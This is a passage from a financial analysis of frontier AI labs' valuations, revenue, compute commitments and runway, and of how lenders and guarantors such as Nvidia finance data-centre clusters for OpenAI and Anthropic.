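This changes Patel's account of the lag, because revenue from a popular model now appears within weeks or months, soon enough for the lab to cite it in the next round. But the revenue needed to justify the valuation is still years away, so investors in 2026 used current revenue as evidence about much larger revenue from models that did not exist yet. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculates that the $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, or seven to ten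 times the run rate in May. It also required gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. With margins below 35 percent, PitchBook's estimate of fair value falls by at least 70 percent.

#### A strong release and a weak one

The release of GPT-6 in September 2026 comes closer to testing the sequence than GPT-5 did. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that users liked the model and sales surged. By the end of that month OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and its revenue run rate had grown about 70 percent since July, according to Nairametrics. Part of that growth probably came before GPT-6, since the run rate had passed $40 billion during the summer.

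Its successor, GPT-6.2, had a weaker reception. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. Meanwhile, OpenAI had reduced its fundraising target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. It had received about $11 billion of that by November 6, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

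A poor reception for GPT-6.2 cannot explain why OpenAI's valuation fell by $10 billion or more, because the lower valuation was reported before the model came out. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) reported it in October, before Anthropic's public filing of October 26, and Mowshowitz, who wrote after that filing, was still waiting for GPT-6.2. The model's reception can also explain only part of two months of flat revenue. Nairametrics attributes the lower valuation to growing doubts about AI infrastructure spending in general, which would also help explain why Anthropic's expected valuation fell in the same month.

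#### What timing cannot show

A lab's valuation could also depend on its rivals' funding rounds. In February 2026, Anthropic raised its $30 billion and OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its own round. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May, and by September OpenAI was seeking a valuation of well over $1 trillion. The Paypers expected the two companies' valuations to serve as reference points for each other. That is plausible, but general optimism about AI would raise both valuations even if neither lab's investors looked at the other lab.

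Release dates are even less informative. Andrews and Farboodi count 16 dates in 2025 on which one of four labs released a major model, and six of those were OpenAI's. A funding round on a random day would therefore usually fall within weeks of a release. Investors also negotiate long before a round closes, and labs may show them unreleased models. Labs tend to raise money when they have a strong model and fast-growing revenue, so the release, the revenue growth and the round come close together whether the model or the revenue persuaded investors.

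### How markets move around releases

Public markets offer a better test because their prices change daily. Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields changed before and after 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it to the end, and it falls when the bond's price rises. For bonds of different lengths, they added up the changes in yield from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then did the same for 30 days on either side. They used a regression to account for overlapping windows. They then repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance produced changes as large.

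Average yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points, starting 10 to 15 trading days before the release. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a result this strong about 4 percent of the time in the shorter window. The figure for the longer window was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved their expected date for general AI closer or further away around the time of each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and showed no clear change around the 13 where it moved further away.

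Standard theory predicts that good news about AI would raise interest rates instead, because people who expect to be richer have less reason to save. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest that bond buyers expect faster growth to raise government revenue much more than spending, which would make government debt safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. Another possible explanation is that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save more. The bond data cannot establish why yields fell, so the fall does not prove that investors expect AI to pay off.

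The effect on a cluster builder's borrowing costs is small. A fall of 0.1 percentage points on $30 billion of debt saves $30 million a year. The extra interest that companies pay above the government's rate is more relevant. Andrews and Farboodi found that it rose around the 13 releases that disappointed forecasters, which fits the idea that a weak model makes money harder to raise. But they used broad corporate bond indexes, and AI companies make up only part of those.

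They found no consistent pattern in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares, even though Nvidia would seem to gain most from a model that leads to bigger clusters. Investors may have anticipated the releases, or 30 dates may be too few to detect an effect in volatile shares.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of the study to 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. Across all the models, the effect was close to zero. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back, which weakens the earlier finding. Results for technology shares were again too noisy to support a conclusion.

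The best-known market reaction to a single model release came after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open model, on January 20, 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement. A week later, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in one day. Press reports cited by Björkegren attributed the loss to R1 and the doubts it raised about AI spending. One event is not enough for a statistical test, and the week's delay means the loss could have had other causes. Private investors did not retreat for long. About two months later, OpenAI had agreed its $40 billion round at nearly twice its valuation of the previous October.

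Spending offers another way to estimate what investors and managers expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and that the spending therefore implies the firms expect an enormous boom. Patel's remark about fear is a reason for some caution, because a company that is mainly afraid of falling behind may spend as much as one that is confident of a profit.

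The sharpest recent reaction followed the report of OpenAI's stalled sales. On December 4, 2026, SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 10 percent and those of the memory chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix by more than 6 percent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. GPT-6.2 was already on sale by then, and investors learned that day how little it had added to OpenAI's revenue.

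## What counts as committed, and how much of it is in hand

OpenAI's flat sales probably alarmed investors because frontier labs have promised to buy far more computing than their current revenue can pay for. Companies call these promises "commitments," but they also use the word for money that investors have promised them, as in "committed capital." Either kind of commitment may be a non-binding statement or an enforceable contract.

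### From an announcement to cash

The table runs from the weakest form of commitment to the strongest.

| Form | What it obliges someone to do | Who can back out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Nothing | Anyone | Stargate's $500 billion |
| Letter of intent | Usually little beyond negotiating or keeping secrets | Either side | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| Conditional tranche | The investor must pay once a condition is met | The investor, if the condition is not met | Part of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI |
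| Cancellable contract | The customer must pay until the notice period ends | Either side, after giving notice | Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX |
| Take-or-pay contract | The customer must pay a minimum even if it uses less | The customer, if the supplier seriously breaks the contract | Anthropic's $110 billion contract with Amazon |
| Cash | Nothing further | Nobody | Money in a lab's bank account |

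Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI shows that an announced sum can be far from the money that follows. In September 2025, the companies announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in portions, as each gigawatt came into use. Even the full amount would have been only $10 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of what Nvidia expects to earn from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips.

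In its quarterly report that November, Nvidia warned that the two companies might never sign a final agreement. Early in 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion had never been a commitment. Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's 2026 funding round.

#### Money that depends on a condition

In OpenAI's 2026 round, Amazon agreed to invest in two tranches, or instalments, with $15 billion paid at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions. Press reports said these included listing its shares on a stock market or achieving artificial general intelligence. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman then said the listing would not happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If the reports about the conditions are right, Amazon probably still had not paid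 the $35 billion in December. The $35 billion is 29 percent of the $122 billion that OpenAI had described as committed capital.

Investors can also use conditions to get a company to do something. In 2025 SoftBank could have halved its planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI had not restructured as a more conventional for-profit company by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank completed the investment.

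Amazon has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion of financing in steps of $5 billion, each released when Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity. Amazon can invest another $20 billion if it chooses. Anthropic can rely less on that money, because meeting a target would not oblige Amazon to invest it.

#### A contract that either side can end

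In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at its Colossus data centers. Musk, who runs SpaceX, then described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short lease because it might need the capacity back, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026).

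By October the companies had amended the contracts several times, raising their maximum value to $120.5 billion through 2029. The monthly payment will rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The contracts still allow cancellation on 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, so the contracts could end around late April and late June.

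From December until the end of June, Anthropic would owe at most about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the headline figure. Losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX a lot of revenue. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic. But SpaceX can also leave the deal, so Anthropic cannot count on having those chips in 2028.

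#### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

Anthropic's take-or-pay contract with Amazon's cloud business requires it to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. Anthropic also owes Google at least $121.3 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), and Microsoft $31.4 billion. The Google contract runs until July 2033 and the Microsoft contract until May 2033, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Spread evenly over the contract periods, the three minimums come to about $32 billion a year.

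A take-or-pay contract binds the customer firmly, but it is still weaker than cash for the supplier, who gets paid only if the customer has the money. Amazon cannot collect $110 billion from a bankrupt company.

### What Anthropic's $900.9 billion includes

Reports in autumn 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments. The September draft of its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, listed at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October version, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Observer reports that the total was $895.4 billion in the November 2 version and $900.9 billion in the November 10 version.

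Some of the increase came from new deals and some from counting more kinds of contract over a longer period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) notes that the September total covered about a decade, while the later one runs to 2045. The last increase, $5.5 billion in eight days, explains little of the gap.

According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the prospectus also contains a much smaller total of $320.0 billion in its table of contractual obligations, almost all of it purchase commitments. The other $575 billion or so is probably mostly leases that have not started, since Radar Digital reports that the full amount covers facilities not yet in operation. Neither total includes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that set no fixed amount.

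About a quarter of the commitments may never fall due. According to Radar Digital, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in agreements that a party has the right to end or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining finance, a site or official approval. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls in the first year.

The SpaceX contracts do not fit that last figure. If both ended by late June 2027, Anthropic would avoid at least $9 billion in payments before the end of September. Either the $900.9 billion leaves out the part of the SpaceX deal that Anthropic can cancel, or the $213.8 billion counts only exit rights that are already usable. In the second case, Anthropic could get out of considerably more than a quarter of its commitments.

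#### When the payments fall due

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. It spent about $9.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $39 billion a year at that pace. Its bill will therefore rise about 80 percent in a year even if it orders nothing more.

According to the prospectus, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. This probably includes the first year's $70.7 billion, although some reports describe the two amounts as separate. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says that about half of the $900.9 billion is due through 2030. The $451.6 billion is almost exactly half, while adding the first year's amount would bring the share to 58 percent.

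If the first year is included, Anthropic owes $381 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. A separate Tom's Hardware estimate, based on the five largest deals, is $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything.

After 2030 the payments fall sharply. The remaining $449 billion, spread over 15 years, averages $30 billion a year, which is less than Anthropic already spends on computing. The difficult years are 2028 to 2030, although the $900 billion headline total makes the distant future look like the problem.

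### How far Anthropic's money reaches

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. This consists of cash, short-term investments and available bank credit lines, so Anthropic would have to borrow some of it.

Anthropic should receive about $78 billion of the $81.3 billion from its stock market listing. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows existing shareholders selling 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion, and the banks take a fee. The $78 billion brings the total to roughly $225 billion. Business partners including Google and Nvidia also planned to buy $26 billion of shares privately alongside the listing. If they bought the full amount, Anthropic has about $250 billion.

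How long $225 billion lasts depends on how much revenue is left for computing after Anthropic has paid its staff, sales partners and other expenses. In the third quarter, revenue was $16.96 billion, the operating loss was $0.57 billion and computing took 58 percent of revenue. That left:

(0.58 × 16.96) − 0.57 ≈ $9.3 billion for computing, or $37 billion a year

The table assumes that Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year and $117 billion a year after that, and raises no more money. It also assumes that other expenses grow at the same rate as revenue where revenue grows, and stay the same where it falls.

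| Revenue compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Left for computing each year ($bn) | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 55 percent and stays there | 0 | January 2029 |
| Falls 27 percent and stays there | 18.5 | Mid-2029 |
| Stays the same | 37 | Early 2030 |
| Grows 14 percent a year | 42, then 14 percent more each year | End of 2030 |

The $26 billion private sale would delay each of the first three dates by three to five months. If the $451.6 billion does not include the first year, those dates come two to six months earlier, and revenue has to grow 25 percent a year for the money to last until the end of 2030.

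Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in one disappointing quarter, so growth of 14 percent a year is a modest requirement. Anthropic can therefore probably pay for what it has already signed unless its revenue falls. To pay an average bill of $117 billion without using its reserves, it would need revenue of about $214 billion a year, just over three times the third-quarter pace. PitchBook's estimate of the revenue needed to justify Anthropic's May valuation is higher still, so enough growth to justify that valuation would also cover the bill.

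The calculation leaves out computing that Anthropic has not yet ordered or priced. If the whole $150 billion to $175 billion without fixed amounts came due before 2031, revenue would have to grow 35 to 38 percent a year. Anthropic would also have to keep signing new contracts to meet growing demand. It says demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, so faster growth would raise both its revenue and its computing bills.

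### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has multi-year contracts with its suppliers but not with most of its customers. Usage-based fees made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, equal to 15 percent of what it owes in the year to September 2027.

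Businesses that want to leave Anthropic have an obvious alternative in OpenAI. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimates that the two companies together receive 86 percent of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, and that Anthropic alone receives 55 percent. Anthropic could lose much of that revenue to a better OpenAI model even if total demand for AI didn't fall.

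Anthropic also depends on its suppliers to sell its product. According to Mint, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also offer other models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, perhaps including rival labs that train on its models' answers. It would lose some of this revenue if it enforced those terms strictly.

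So far, customers have used their freedom to buy more. Observer reports that customers who were already buying in the third quarter of 2025 spent about nine times as much a year later. That figure excludes fixed-price consumer plans, and it is weak evidence of what customers would do if a rival had a clearly better model for a year.

Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. These contracts make its revenue safer but lower its margin somewhat, and they would need to grow enormously to cover its bills.

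Cutting back on serving customers would save Anthropic relatively little. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 on serving paying customers, and at least two-thirds on training, research and internal use. If customers left, Anthropic could run more research on the idle chips, but under take-or-pay contracts it would still owe the same amount. A lab with cancellable contracts could instead reduce its research and keep the cash.

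### OpenAI's three totals

OpenAI's total has been harder to determine because the published figures include different things. In autumn 2025, Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, for roughly 30 gigawatts. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost of building a one-gigawatt site or renting one for five years. The $1.4 trillion included plans and preliminary agreements as well as contracts. One of those preliminary agreements, a letter of intent with Nvidia, covered 10 gigawatts.

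In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. This is a budget, and it ends several years earlier than the $1.4 trillion plan. The $665 billion figure in press reports on OpenAI's forecasts also seems to be a budget for training and running models through 2030. The two figures are close enough that they may differ mainly in rounding or in which costs they include.

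HSBC expected OpenAI's computing commitments to reach $1.4 trillion by 2033, with $792 billion of that falling before the end of 2030, according to Lichtenberg (2025), *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*. Most of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion therefore comes from leaving out 2031 to 2033. The remaining $192 billion of the drop looks like a real reduction from what HSBC had expected.

None of the three figures is a list of binding contracts like the one in Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI's largest cloud contracts add up to nearly $600 billion, with $250 billion for Microsoft, $38 billion for Amazon and a reported $300 billion for Oracle. But some of those payments fall after 2030, and the $600 billion budget may include computing from other suppliers.

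#### How far OpenAI's money reaches

OpenAI does not publish its cash balance. Its 2026 round provides $87 billion, excluding Amazon's $35 billion, and it had raised another $11 billion by early November. The $98 billion total is only a proxy for its reserves, because it leaves out the cash OpenAI had at the start of the year and what it has spent since.

OpenAI probably spent about $40 billion on computing in 2026, judging by Patel's estimates of its capacity and rent. That leaves $560 billion of the budget for 2027 to 2030, an average of $140 billion a year. Its 2026 revenue should be around $35 billion, since the run rate rose from $24 billion in March to $50 billion in the autumn. CNBC reported that OpenAI expected more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $35 billion to $280 billion, it would rise 68 percent a year and total about $604 billion over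 those four years.

The share of that revenue that must go to computing, if OpenAI raises nothing more, is:

(560 − 98) / 604 ≈ 76 percent

Anthropic had about 55 percent of its revenue left for computing in the third quarter. With the same share, OpenAI would be $130 billion short of what it needs for computing by the end of 2030, even if it met its own revenue forecast. If its revenue were 20 percent below forecast each year, similar to its miss in November 2026, OpenAI would need to spend 96 percent of its revenue on computing.

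Amazon's $35 billion would only lower the required share from 76 to 71 percent, so OpenAI's plan depends on future investors much more than Anthropic's does. OpenAI could still change the plan, but how easily depends on how much of the $600 billion is under firm contract.

### HSBC's missing $207 billion

The best-known estimate of OpenAI's funding gap comes from HSBC, whose analysts calculated in November 2025 that the company would be $207 billion short by 2030 and would have to borrow, sell shares or earn more to cover it. They expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud computing and AI infrastructure from late 2025 to 2030, and to have revenue of just over $213 billion in 2030.

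HSBC's revenue forecast was not pessimistic. The bank expected OpenAI's consumer products to reach 44 percent of the world's adults by 2030, up from 10 percent in 2025. It assumed that about a tenth of users would pay and that AI companies would take some of the digital advertising market.

Lichtenberg also mentions a data center rental bill of $620 billion, which should not be added to the $792 billion or subtracted from it, because most of the capacity it covers would open after 2030. The Financial Times, which first reported the estimate, described it as the yearly rent once all 36 gigawatts that OpenAI was aiming for were running. That would be about $17 billion per gigawatt a year, a little above Patel's range for long contracts.

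#### The assumption that matters most

HSBC must have expected OpenAI to cover $585 billion of the $792 billion in costs, all but the $207 billion gap, from its existing funds and from revenue after other expenses. But if revenue grew at a constant rate from about $13 billion in 2025 to $213 billion in 2030, it would total only about $470 billion from 2026 to 2030, before staff costs. HSBC must have assumed that much of the growth would come early, or that OpenAI could pay some of the costs later. If early growth were slower, the gap would be larger.

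For a given percentage change, computing costs affect the gap most. Cutting them by a tenth would shrink it by $79 billion. HSBC calculated that doubling the share of users who pay, from 10 to 20 percent, would add $194 billion of revenue. At that rate, raising the share by a tenth, to 11 percent, would add about $19 billion. But the share of paying users is harder to predict, and doubling it would nearly close the gap by itself.

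In 2026 OpenAI made its plan more affordable, largely by planning to buy less computing. Its $600 billion budget is $192 billion below HSBC's figure, enough to close 93 percent of the funding gap. HSBC's $792 billion would rent 79 gigawatts for a year at $10 billion per gigawatt, while OpenAI's $600 billion would rent 40 to 60 gigawatts at Patel's more recent prices of $10 billion to $15 billion.

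OpenAI's revenue was around $35 billion in 2026 and would have to grow 57 percent a year to reach the $213 billion HSBC projects for 2030. It grew much faster than that in 2026 as a whole, but hardly at all in October and November.

Investors have also provided $98 billion without known conditions, which would fill nearly half of HSBC's original funding gap if HSBC had not already counted any of it. Together with the smaller budget, this money would more than close the gap on HSBC's own assumptions. That result depends on revenue arriving early and on OpenAI spending most of it on computing, which is why the calculation from OpenAI's own targets leaves a shortfall of $130 billion.

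HSBC thought debt would perhaps be the hardest way to fill the gap, because Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily and investors were becoming nervous about AI borrowing. OpenAI's largest new source of money in 2026 was share sales.

### The companies' reply

In a podcast interview in late 2025, the host asked Altman how a company with OpenAI's revenue could make such large commitments. Altman offered to find buyers for the host's shares and said, "Enough." He later said that the $1.4 trillion in commitments was spread over eight years and that OpenAI expected its annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

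Anthropic makes a similar case. It told investors that computing is becoming the main limit on AI and that the company has to reserve capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It can point to its revenue per dollar spent on computing, which rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 as capacity it had ordered earlier came into use. In the third quarter the figure fell to about $1.70, partly because Anthropic had bought expensive short-term computing.

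Spreading the payments over time does make the totals much less alarming. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first year, about 8 percent of its $900.9 billion total, and already has more than three times that first-year amount. Comparing the full total with one year's revenue, as many headlines do, leaves out how many years Anthropic has to pay it.

Matching commitments to growth is harder, because the lab has to guess the growth before it signs. If it orders computing capacity five quarters ahead and expects revenue to keep growing 47 percent a quarter, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter, it will plan for almost seven times its current revenue. If growth slows to 20 percent a quarter, which is still very fast, revenue will be only two and a half times its current level when payment is due.

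Anthropic has some protection against such a mistake because it can cancel some of its contracts. Ending the SpaceX deal would save about $37 billion a year, which is what Anthropic's third-quarter revenue left for computing on an annualized basis. Anthropic can't exit its larger contracts on comparable terms. Some of its suppliers also still have to borrow the money for the chips and buildings. If this financing becomes scarce or more expensive, the computing could arrive late or not at all, according to the prospectus.

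## How lenders fund clusters for tenants that lose money

Companies that build clusters for frontier labs borrow most of the money and have to repay it from the rent, so they depend on tenants that have mostly lost money. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, the kind that cautious lenders trust (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Anthropic could not buy its own chips in June 2026 because it had no credit rating at all, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

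Lenders nevertheless agreed to provide $35 billion that month, and another $63 billion in October, for chips that Anthropic will use. They lent against the lease and the chips, and in both deals a much richer company also promised to absorb part of any loss.

### From the lease to the loan

Once a lab has signed a long lease, the developer borrows against the future rent from banks and credit funds, usually through a special-purpose company like the single-project companies in Anthropic's buildout. The building or the chips serve as collateral. If the borrower stops paying, the lenders can seize and sell that collateral, but they usually have no claim on the other property of the companies behind the project.

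The lenders release the loan in stages, and interest builds up during this period while no rent comes in. Once the lab moves in, its rent pays the running costs first, then the interest and an instalment of the loan, and the owner keeps what is left.

The June deal to finance the chips for Anthropic's buildout shows why so many companies prefer this arrangement. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google was already spending record sums and did not want the chips on its books. Broadcom, which resells Google's chips, did not want to tie up its capital in them either. Outside investors, mainly Apollo and Blackstone, therefore funded about a gigawatt of chips. Broadcom described the deal as the first under a program to supply more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would cost about $700 billion at the price of the first gigawatt.

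### Whether the rent covers the debt

Lenders judge such a loan largely by its debt service coverage ratio:

coverage = (rent − running costs) / (interest and principal due)

At a ratio of 1, the rent exactly covers the payments to lenders. Below 1, the owner has to cover the shortfall with other money. Lenders want a margin above 1 in case rent arrives late or costs rise.

Suppose the owner of a one-gigawatt site borrows $40 billion at 7 percent. That rate is realistic, since Google-backed data center projects pay a median of 7.1 percent, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's formula for turning a purchase price into an annual cost gives a yearly payment of about $9.8 billion on a five-year loan and $5.7 billion on a ten-year loan. Patel puts long-term rents at $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, and the table assumes running costs of $1 billion.

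| Yearly rent ($bn) | Coverage, five-year loan | Coverage, ten-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 12 | 1.13 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 1.44 | 2.46 |

At the lowest rent, the five-year loan fails the coverage test and the ten-year loan passes easily, although the site, tenant and interest rate are the same. At that rent, a lender that requires coverage of 1.3 would lend about $28 billion over five years, leaving $16 billion of a $44 billion site to be funded by shareholders or by lenders willing to take more risk. Over ten years, the same rent would support a loan of $49 billion, which is more than the site costs.

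The lender can offer a ten-year loan only if the chips will still earn rent in the later years. After five years of payments, the owner still owes $23 billion on the ten-year loan. If newer chips have made the old ones worthless by then, the building is the only collateral left. How much anyone will lend therefore depends on how long chips stay useful, which nobody knows for the newest ones.

Separate loans for the building and the chips reduce the problem. If $30 billion of the $40 billion pays for chips over five years and the other $10 billion pays for the building over twenty, the yearly payment falls to about $8.3 billion, and coverage at a rent of $10 billion rises from 0.92 to 1.09. Real deals divide the debt this way. Anthropic's chip leases run for five years, while OpenAI's lease on its planned Ohio campus runs for twenty and excludes the chips.

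### What happens if the tenant stops paying

Coverage ratios assume that the tenant keeps paying. Suppose a lab paying $12 billion a year fails after two years. At that point, the lenders are still owed $26 billion on a five-year loan or $34 billion on a ten-year loan. If the owner finds another tenant at half the rent, $5 billion a year remains after running costs. That covers about half of the annual payments on the five-year loan, or 88 percent of those on the ten-year loan.

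A lender can charge a landlord more interest when the tenant is financially weak, but the extra interest is small compared with the possible loss. Raising the rate on the five-year loan from 7 to 9 percent brings in about $0.5 billion more a year, or $2.6 billion over the term. If the tenant fails after two years and the lender recovers half of what it is owed, the lender loses about $13 billion. The higher rate covers this risk only if the chance of such a failure is below about 18 percent.

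Lenders who think the chance is higher than that will refuse the loan or ask someone with better credit to share any loss. Suppliers have a reason to agree, because the loan pays for their chips. Google has also guaranteed leases for companies that switched from cryptocurrency mining to data centers, where Anthropic will use Google's chips. The Decoder counts ten such projects, totaling 2.4 gigawatts. Google could owe up to $44 billion if every lease failed, but it records only $815 million as a liability. Companies generally record a guarantee at an estimated value, which is far below the maximum loss when they think a default is unlikely.

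### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

The largest guarantee so far is Nvidia's support for a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build, own and run the data center, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years, according to Nvidia (2026). The plan is for 8 gigawatts of server power. Nvidia agreed to support the first 4.25 gigawatts and can choose to support the rest later.

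The talks began with a much larger guarantee. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion, covering the lease and the construction debt for the whole campus. The Straits Times covered that report in *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. The guarantee would not have covered the chips, for which Nvidia was discussing up to $350 billion of separate financing. Nvidia's shares fell 5 percent after the Journal's report.

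Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was below $120 billion by August 14 and that Nvidia signed for at most $105 billion three days later. Analyst Alan Howard thought Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" for its investors, as quoted in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

More than four-fifths of the reduction came from leaving out the second half of the campus, which accounted for $125 billion of the original $250 billion. For the half it does support, Nvidia's maximum is only about a sixth lower than under the original proposal. If Nvidia later extends the guarantee to the whole campus on similar terms, the total would be around $200 billion.

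#### What would make Nvidia pay

Nvidia's promise is a residual value guarantee, which sets a minimum value for each lease. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia generally covers the gap between that minimum and what SB Energy recovers by renting the building to someone else or selling it. For example, if the minimum for one building were $11 billion and SB Energy sold the building for $8 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion.

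After a default, Nvidia can also take over the lease, make SB Energy look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, citing Nvidia's filing). OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia spends, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The guarantee can last 20 years for each lease, but it ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

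According to Perera (2026), who examined SB Energy's filings for its planned stock market listing, the landlord must notify both the tenant and Nvidia after a missed rent payment. Each then gets a period in which it may pay the overdue rent, though Nvidia has no duty to pay at that point. If nobody pays and the default qualifies, Nvidia can check the claim and choose a remedy. The lengths of the two payment periods are blacked out in the public filing, so outsiders cannot tell how long lenders might wait.

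Sources differ somewhat on how much of the rent is protected. *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites people who say Nvidia is backing the value of the data center but not OpenAI's continuing rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says the company's support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value. This broader description would help explain why the cap comes to about $25 billion per gigawatt, well above the $14 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a site without its computing hardware.

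#### Nothing is guaranteed until a building opens

The $105 billion covers nine buildings, and the guarantee for each one starts only when that building is complete and ready for service. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in its financial year beginning on January 31, 2028, and the rest by 2030. If OpenAI failed during construction, the lenders could not ask Nvidia to pay for an unfinished building.

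SB Energy therefore still needs investors who will accept the construction risk. When Nvidia signed, SB Energy had not decided how much of the project to fund with shareholders' money. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) cites people who expected some of that money to come from SoftBank and from SB Energy's listing, with loans and perhaps bonds to follow. Hindustan Times puts the target for the listing at $5 billion to $7 billion, far less than the roughly $60 billion that the 4.25-gigawatt site could cost at Epoch's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt.

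The guarantee still makes these loans easier to get. A construction lender usually expects a longer-term lender to take over when the building opens, and a guarantee that starts on that date makes that more likely. Perera notes that SB Energy says its ability to finance the campus depends in significant part on Nvidia's guarantee. SB Energy's data center business had earned no revenue by November 2026.

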